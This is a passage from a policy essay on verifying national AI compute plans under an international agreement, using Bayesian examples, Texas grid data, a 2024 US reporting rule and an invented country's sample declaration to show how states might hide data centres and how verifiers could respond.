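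Now suppose that the state must name sites, dates and megawatts, and that it "fulfils" the plan if the result is within an agreed margin above or below the declared figures. Suppose also that honest states fulfil their plans 80 per cent of the time, and that states with hidden programmes do so only 40 per cent of the time, because those programmes use some of the chips, power and engineers that the declared plan needs. The table shows the expected results for 100 such states.

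| | Fulfil the plan | Miss the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 90 honest states | 72 | 18 |
| 10 states with a hidden programme | 4 | 6 |
| Probability of a hidden programme | 4 in 76, about 5% | 6 in 24, or 25% |

A fulfilled plan halves the verifier's estimate of the probability that a state is cheating. A missed plan raises it to only 25 per cent, so an accusation would usually be wrong. Asking the state to explain would do little harm. For ambiguous findings in general, Baker and colleagues also recommend that the verifier first ask for clarification, then carry out a focused investigation, and only later demand more intrusive checks, a temporary pause in the use of a cluster, or partial penalties.

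A verifier could learn much more from asking why a state missed its target than from the miss itself. Suppose that 90 per cent of honest states can document the reason for a delay, for example with a cancelled order and a letter from the electricity company, but only 30 per cent of cheating states can produce documents that survive checking. Producing such documents would lower the probability that the state is cheating from 25 per cent back to 10, while failing to produce them would raise it to 70 per cent, enough to justify a demand for inspections.

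These results assume that honest states fulfil their plans 80 per cent of the time and cheats 40 per cent. A rich state that could buy as many chips as it wanted might complete every declared data centre and build a secret one as well. If cheats fulfilled their plans as often as honest states did, the verifier's estimate would stay at 10 per cent whether or not a plan was fulfilled. A careful cheat might even fulfil its plan more often than honest states, to avoid attention. If cheats did so 90 per cent of the time, a fulfilled plan would raise the probability of a hidden programme to 11 per cent, and a missed one would lower it to 5 per cent.

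Honest states may also be less reliable than the example assumes, since several governments have greatly exceeded or delayed their compute plans. If honest states fulfilled their plans 50 per cent of the time and cheats 40 per cent of the time, the probability that a state was cheating would be 8 per cent after a fulfilled plan and 12 per cent after a missed one. The verifier could hardly base a decision on that difference. A plan for the next 18 months would be more informative than a ten-year plan because honest states would be more likely to keep to it.

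A government could also cheat by padding its plan. The country with 1.3 million accelerators could have declared 2,600 megawatts instead of 2,000, which would be enough for all of them at 2 kilowatts each. But it would have to build the extra 600 megawatts by the end of 2029, at named sites if the agreement required them. If inspectors found empty fields there, the government would have to explain both the missing buildings and the accelerators it had bought for them. It could postpone the buildings once or twice, as honest developers often do. Padding would therefore give it a few years, which might be long enough given how fast AI advances.

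A padded plan would work much better if it gave only a national total and named no sites. The government could then claim that any new data centre was part of the 600 megawatts, or say that a company had not yet chosen a location. The verifier would also need to know which chips were already in the country. Without delivery records, nobody would have noticed the 300,000 extra accelerators.

### Reassurance between rivals

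Governments might exchange compute plans to reassure each other as well as to detect cheating. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that the United States and China share the locations of major AI data centres and information about their AI systems' capabilities. This would help each side judge whether the other was approaching a dangerous level of AI, and would prepare for later verification. The proposal concerns present facilities, but the same reasoning applies to plans, because a government that fears losing its lead cares at least as much about what its rival will have in three years as about what the rival has now.

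Whether a plan reassures a rival depends on what the rival expected. Suppose one government thinks another could add anywhere from 2 to 8 gigawatts of compute by 2029 and, to be safe, prepares for 8. If the other government declares 3 gigawatts at sites that inspectors can visit, the first may decide it needs less compute. But if the first had expected only 2, it might order more chips to keep up, so even an honest, accurate plan could speed up a race.

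The four-month wait in the London Naval Treaty deliberately gave rivals time to react. In AI, a rival could respond within four months by placing billions of dollars of orders, and the governments might then react to each other's orders.

Published targets can already prompt rivals to build more compute. A formal declaration that only repeated China's 2030 target or the size of America's Stargate programme would therefore give them little new reason to build. The risk would come from unpublished details, such as an approved military cluster, which would also be the details of most interest to a verifier.

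Governments could reduce the risk by sending their plans only to an international verifier, but this would remove most of the reassurance. The verifier might announce that a country's construction matched its plan without saying what the plan was. A rival that suspected the plan was enormous would still not know its size.

A declared compute plan would be more reassuring alongside an agreed limit. If two countries had each agreed to stay below 5 gigawatts, a plan for 3 would show that the country declaring it intended to keep the agreement, and neither could gain much by racing to match it. Without a limit, a rival could treat the same plan as a target to beat. Iran's enrichment plan reassured other governments, to the extent that it did, because Iran had promised to stay within it.

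Some governments may also fear that a list of planned sites could help an enemy choose targets for missiles or sabotage. Baker and colleagues raise this concern about declarations of existing clusters and respond that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But both had enough weapons to retaliate, and a country with a few large data centres may have no comparable protection.

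MIRI's draft agreement would give states more reason for this worry. Scher and colleagues want states to gather their chips in declared facilities partly so that other governments could more easily disable the chips if a state broke the agreement. As a last resort, the draft would permit narrow military strikes on projects to build superintelligence. A government that took these risks seriously might declare a region instead of an address for as long as it could, and inspectors would then have no specific site to watch.

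## Who would declare a compute plan, and what should it contain?

The ten-year plan clause covers only plans that the "appropriate authorities" have approved, and many countries have no such authority for AI compute. A data centre in Texas may need an air pollution permit from the state and a connection from the grid operator, but neither body decides how much compute the country should have. If negotiators copied the nuclear wording, China would have to declare its ministry's target, while the United States could plausibly declare nothing.

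An agreement could avoid this by counting any official approval of an individual project. But a project passes through several approvals, and some come years before anyone knows whether it will go ahead. Britain's nuclear regulator even collects plans that are still waiting for approval. For data centres, that rule would produce a list mostly of projects nobody will build. The agreement would have to name the event after which a project must be declared.

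### When does a private project become a plan?

The table compares the main candidates. The times are rough estimates for large sites.

| Trigger | Time before opening | Projects that never open | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet strategy | Five years or more | Hard to count, because strategies name few projects | A ministry |
| Request for a grid connection | Two to five years in Texas, up to ten elsewhere | Probably most | Grid operator |
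| Planning or environmental permit | One to three years | Unknown | Local authority or environmental regulator |
| Financing decision | One to two years | Probably few | The company and its lenders |
| Chip order or export licence | Months to two years | Probably few, but the chips can go to another site | Chip seller, exporting government |

A permit shows where a site will be and often how large its generators are, but a national government might have to collect permits from hundreds of local offices. Politicians can also reverse permitting decisions. Texas stopped reviewing data centre permits for part of 2026 while it audited the industry. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*, the reviews then resumed and SpaceX received an air pollution permit for a $24 billion data centre. But Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a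 moratorium when she takes office in January 2027. A government that declared every permitted project in December might have to withdraw many of them a month later.

A financing decision is better evidence that a company intends to build. But the largest technology companies pay for many data centres out of their own revenue, so there may be no loan to report. A board can also approve a year's budget without dividing it among sites, and governments usually have no right to see board minutes.

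Chip orders are the firmest evidence, but they come latest. An American export rule of January 2025 required licence applications to include a purchase order or contract for the actual volume of chips, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains. A government that issues such licences learns about foreign data centres before they open. But an American company that buys chips for a site in Ohio needs no export licence, so a trigger based on export licences would miss most of the largest buyers.

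### How many Texas projects get built?

Grid requests leave the best records, and Texas publishes unusually detailed figures. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of the state. *ERCOT Update*, by its chief executive, Vegas (2026), puts requests from large new users at about 474 gigawatts, about 90 per cent of it for data centres. That is more than five times the grid's record demand of 91 gigawatts, set in July 2026.

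Few of these projects have got far. In April 2026, ERCOT (2026) had requests for 445.8 gigawatts. It had received no studies for 321 gigawatts and was reviewing another 93.7. A further 22 gigawatts had met its planning requirements. Only 9.1 gigawatts had permission to draw power, and about a third of that was not yet operating. Many developers applied only recently, so these figures do not mean that the other 98 per cent will fail.

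Projects whose opening dates have passed are a better guide. *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes* (Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel, 2025) reported that data centres due to open between 2022 and 2024 drew 49.8 per cent of the power they had requested. Large new users of all kinds opened about 220 days late on average. Some projects had no signed contract, only a letter from an officer of the local grid company attesting that the demand was coming. Of the power covered by such letters and due in 2024, 55.4 per cent was in service by February 2025.

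ERCOT applies these rates as discounts. Its *2025 RTP Load Update* (2025) counts a project with a signed contract in full, but counts a data centre with only a letter at 49.8 per cent of 55.4 per cent. A 100-megawatt data centre with only a letter therefore counts as about 28 megawatts.

A site that has been built as declared may still use much less power than it was approved for, because operators ask for spare capacity and fill their buildings gradually. In May 2026, ERCOT had approved 9,062 megawatts for connection, but the users' peaks that month added up to only 4,145 megawatts (ERCOT 2026). A verifier who compared a declared site with its electricity bill could easily conclude that half the site had not been built.

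Grid forecasts also change quickly. In 2024 the local grid companies expected data centres to add 29.6 gigawatts by 2030, and a year later they expected 78. Their figures for 2026 implied a peak demand of about 368 gigawatts in 2032. ERCOT (2026) admits that few in the industry considered this forecast credible, and describes it as "not a prediction of what will be built".

To correct it, ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) offered the state's utility regulator two methods. One scaled the requests by the share of earlier projects that had connected on time. The other, which ERCOT preferred, counted only projects that qualified for its first group study, Batch Zero. To qualify, a developer had to post $50,000 in security for each megawatt. ERCOT also planned to ask a sample of developers for documents such as equipment orders, land agreements, construction contracts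 and agreements with future users.

These conditions removed most of the requested power. *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (Weber, 2026) reports that ERCOT included 362 projects with 191.8 gigawatts in the study and left out 373 projects with more than 300 gigawatts. The shorter list is still twice the grid's record demand, so it must also contain many projects that will be late, smaller than planned or never built.

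A request for power is therefore too weak a trigger for an AI agreement. A better rule would make a project declarable when its developer signs a grid agreement and posts security, starts work on the site, or orders chips for it, whichever comes first. The rule on early design information for nuclear plants likewise uses the earlier of two events. The AI rule needs more than one trigger because some sites never request a grid connection. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) points out that the state's audit may not cover data centres that generate all their own power, or those in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region.

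The state would send the declaration to the verifier, and national law would have to require companies to supply the information, as it already does for chemical forecasts.

### The American proposal of 2024

The closest precedent for declaring planned compute is a rule for regular reports that the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had told the department to collect reports from companies developing very large models and from anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster. BIS sent companies a first compulsory survey in January 2024.

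A company would have had to notify BIS if it was doing either of these things, or planned to within six months:

- training a model with more than 10^26 operations
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a peak above 10^20 operations per second for AI training, whose machines were linked at more than 300 gigabits per second

The draft excluded the shortcut that skips zeros and counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, but it did not specify the length of the numbers. A cluster would have reached the threshold with about 101,000 H200s if performance were measured on 16-bit numbers, but with about 50,500 if it were measured on 8-bit numbers. A cluster of 100,000 would therefore have been covered only under the 8-bit measure.

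Companies would have sent their notices by the 15th of January, April, July and October, each covering plans for the next six months. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, which a company would have had 30 days to answer, with another 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify one. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing.

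This timetable would have required even very fast builders to report a cluster before it opened. Suppose a company decides on 16 April 2027 to build a cluster in 122 days, the time xAI needed for its first one in Memphis. It would have to report the cluster by 15 July, about a month before opening it on 16 August.

The draft was weaker on clusters. The executive order required companies to report their clusters' location and total computing power, but the follow-up topics in the draft all concerned models. These included how a company trained and protected its models, who held the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and how the models had performed when testers tried to make them misbehave. A company could have covered all these topics without describing the next data center it planned.

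BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the reports would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months' work for one employee. The industry had more reason to worry about secrecy than about the workload. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive", promised to keep it confidential, and asked for comments on how to store it, how often to collect it and where to set the thresholds.

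The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to secure supplies for national defence. Another objection, raised by Republican critics, was that this law did not authorise routine reports on commercial AI. BIS argued in the draft that makers of military equipment would come to depend on such models, so the government needed to know who could build them and how reliable the models were.

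President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes it as repealed. BIS does not appear to have finalized the reporting rule or formally withdrawn it. Companies therefore never sent the quarterly notices, so nobody knows how accurate six-month plans would have been.

The government also gave up two export rules that could have produced similar information. In May 2025 BIS told its officers not to enforce a rule from that January that required exporters to attach their purchase orders. A later draft rule linked export licences to planned computing capacity and put shipments of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in the lightest category, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. The Commerce Department withdrew that draft on 13 March 2026, Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws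 Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported.

### Duties already in force

Texas already requires developers to report planned data centres, though it does so to protect its grid. Senate Bill 6, in force since June 2025, applies to new electricity users of 75 megawatts or more. Each applicant must disclose whether it has made a similar request elsewhere in Texas and whether it will have backup generators that can meet at least half the site's demand (POWER, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*, 2026). It must also show that it controls the site and commit money before ERCOT, the grid operator, studies the project.

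ERCOT's group study will then assign each project an amount of power for every year from 2028 to 2032, so Texas will soon hold a five-year plan for much of its future data centre capacity. The plan will not include which chips the buildings will contain, and the federal government would have to ask Texas for it.

Since 2024, the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive has required operators of data centres that are already operating and have at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report every year on matters such as location, installed power and energy use. This threshold is 1/150 of the Texan one, which suggests that reporting on small sites is practical. The directive exempts data centres that serve only defence or civil protection.

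### A declaration by Graustark

The following declaration is an illustration for an invented country, Graustark, with invented sites and numbers. An AI agreement obliges Graustark to declare every data centre that will need at least 10 megawatts, about the smallest size that satellite images reliably reveal. "Power" means the maximum that the whole site can draw, including cooling. To keep the arithmetic simple, all the chips are H200s, and each needs 1.74 kilowatts, including its share of the building's other power use.

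On 31 December 2026, Graustark has 900 megawatts in operation. The first tier of its declaration lists each site that will open in the next 12 months.

| Site | Owner | Main user | Power | Chips | Opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northport, Harbour Road | Private cloud company | AI developer in Graustark | 120 MW | 68,000 | June 2027 |
| Edelweiss University | State | Researchers | 40 MW | 22,000 | October 2027 |

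For the second and third years, Graustark declares individual projects but gives only a region, a range for the number of chips and a period of time for each. The developers have not ordered chips yet, so an exact number would be a guess.

| Project | Power | Opening | Evidence that it is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern province | 200–400 MW | Mid-2028 to mid-2029 | Grid agreement, land purchase |
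| Southern province | 100–250 MW | 2029 | Grid agreement, security posted |

The third tier contains only national ranges. Graustark expects to have between 1,450 and 2,300 megawatts at the end of 2030, and between 1,600 and 3,000 at the end of 2031. It makes no forecast for later years, because the range would soon become so wide that it would be consistent with any finding.

Some companies already publish most of what the second tier requires. Galaxy (2026), an American data centre developer, named five Texas projects to investors, each between 700 and 1,000 megawatts, and gave the status of each in ERCOT's study. It expects one, Helios II, to start drawing power in 2028.

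Graustark has to explain in its next declaration any new sites, cancelled projects, increases of more than 10 per cent above the declared figure or range, shortfalls of more than 30 per cent, and delays of more than nine months. The rule is stricter about increases than shortfalls, as the rules on chemical plants are. If the limit on delays had been six months, the average large project in Texas would have needed an explanation.

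| Project | Position on 31 December 2027 | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Northport | Opened in August with 120 MW and 68,000 chips | Not required |
| Edelweiss University | Now due in March 2028 | Not required |
| Eastern province | Now a named site, Ganlook, with 450 MW and 255,000 chips due in November 2028 | A second customer signed in September; contract and revised grid agreement attached |
| Southern province | Cancelled | Lenders withdrew; letter from the bank attached |
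| Westmark, a new site | Opened in October with 60 MW and 34,000 chips | A company converted an empty factory; lease and chip order attached |

The Westmark factory was not in the first declaration because nobody had planned it then. Graustark also has to report a new site or a large increase before the chips arrive, and it reported Westmark in July. If it had waited until the annual declaration, the site would have operated for months without the verifier's knowledge.

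Graustark's first declaration implied a total of 1,060 megawatts at the end of 2027, and the actual total was 1,080. A verifier who received only national figures would have seen a 2 per cent error and asked no questions, even though one declared site had not opened and there was a new site that the declaration had not listed.

The second declaration also gives both the old range for the end of 2031 and a new one, 1,700 to 2,800 megawatts. Without the old figures, a government could revise its forecast a little every year and always appear to have been right.

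### Padding the plan and splitting the sites

Suppose Graustark wants to build a secret 300-megawatt data centre and adds an imaginary 300-megawatt project to its second tier to account for the chips. The verifier could demand the kinds of evidence ERCOT asks for. At the Texan rate, the developer would have to post $15 million in security. It would lose at least $12 million of that if it withdrew, under the rules proposed there in August 2026. That might deter a speculator, but a real data centre of this size costs billions, and a government could repay the developer.

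A better reply is to let entries expire. If a project does not become a named site within three years, it lapses, and Graustark cannot transfer its megawatts to a site elsewhere. Graustark then cannot use the imaginary project to explain a building that inspectors find in another province. It could still use the project to explain a stock of unused chips for up to three years, although inspectors could ask to see them in storage. The national ranges lack these safeguards, so the verifier should never accept them as an explanation for chips.

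Graustark could also build thirty sites of 9 megawatts each. None would reach the threshold, but together they could power about 155,000 H200s. The agreement could count sites under common ownership together and require the state to declare the number of smaller sites in each region. In its audit of Texan projects, ERCOT asks who owns and controls each one, and it sent its survey to 214 medium-sized data centres (25 to 75 megawatts) and 247 larger ones.

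The American draft of 2024 instead counted machines as one cluster if fast links connected them, even through other machines, so dividing a cluster among several buildings would not have avoided the rule. This works mainly for training, because a company that only runs copies of a finished model can spread them over unconnected sites. If a government helped to create thirty apparently unrelated owners, neither rule would catch them. Only records of chip sales might then show that the country had more chips than its declared sites could hold.

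### Military sites and capacity abroad

Governments will want to leave out military data centres. The EU's directive does so, and the national security exclusion in America's Additional Protocol permits similar omissions. Rather than omit its military chips, Graustark could declare a single total for them, without locations. If suppliers had delivered 500,000 chips, civilian sites held 440,000 and the military declared 50,000, the verifier would only have to ask about the remaining 10,000.

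But a state that can declare any number of chips as military can always make its declared totals add up. The agreement could cap the number of chips exempt from inspection, say at 50,000, so that a state that cheated could hide no more than that. A country with a large military AI programme would probably reject a low cap, while a high one would leave room for the programme that the agreement was supposed to prevent. Solving this would require some access to military sites, however the declaration form is worded.

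When a company rents capacity abroad, both countries could report the contract. Suppose a company in Graustark rents 50 megawatts in a neighbouring country. The neighbour would name the company as the site's main user, and Graustark would declare the rental. The verifier could then compare the two entries, as the IAEA compares exports with imports. The American draft would have covered the foreign branches of American companies, but someone who only rented a cluster might not have "come into possession" of it.

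The comparison fails if the neighbour has not joined the agreement, or if the company rents through a series of intermediaries. Rentals can also begin and end between two declarations. The agreement could require hosts to report large new customers within 30 days, but hosts would need to know who their customers' customers were, and many cloud companies do not.

### Commercial secrets and leaks

Developers in Texas have shown how much confidentiality matters to them. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered the audit of their projects and threatened to deny power to those that did not cooperate. ERCOT asked more than 250 questions and promised to keep individual answers confidential. By 3 December, 95 per cent of the projects had replied, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT then asked them for permission to publish their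 energy and water use, noise levels and GPS coordinates, but only six of more than 400 projects were willing.

The two requests differed in more than secrecy, since the first came with a threat and the second was optional. But they suggest that companies will give a regulator a lot of information if they have to and their competitors cannot read it. ERCOT thinks exact locations were part of the problem, and it now asks only for permission to publish the county.

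Graustark's first two tiers should therefore go to the verifier in confidence, while the national ranges could be public. A company might also replace its main user's name with a code that inspectors could check on site. This would protect the company from competitors, but perhaps not from foreign governments, because an international verifier would employ people from rival countries.

Someone may eventually leak the declaration, as a diplomat leaked Iran's enrichment plan. The verifier can limit the damage by showing inspectors only the entries for sites they are about to visit, and by keeping floor plans and details of security arrangements at the sites. The plan's short horizon also helps, because a list of chip orders loses most of its commercial value within a year or two, once the data centres have opened and Nvidia has released better chips. But a site's address stays useful to an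 attacker for as long as the building stands, and confidentiality rules can't take it back once other governments know it.
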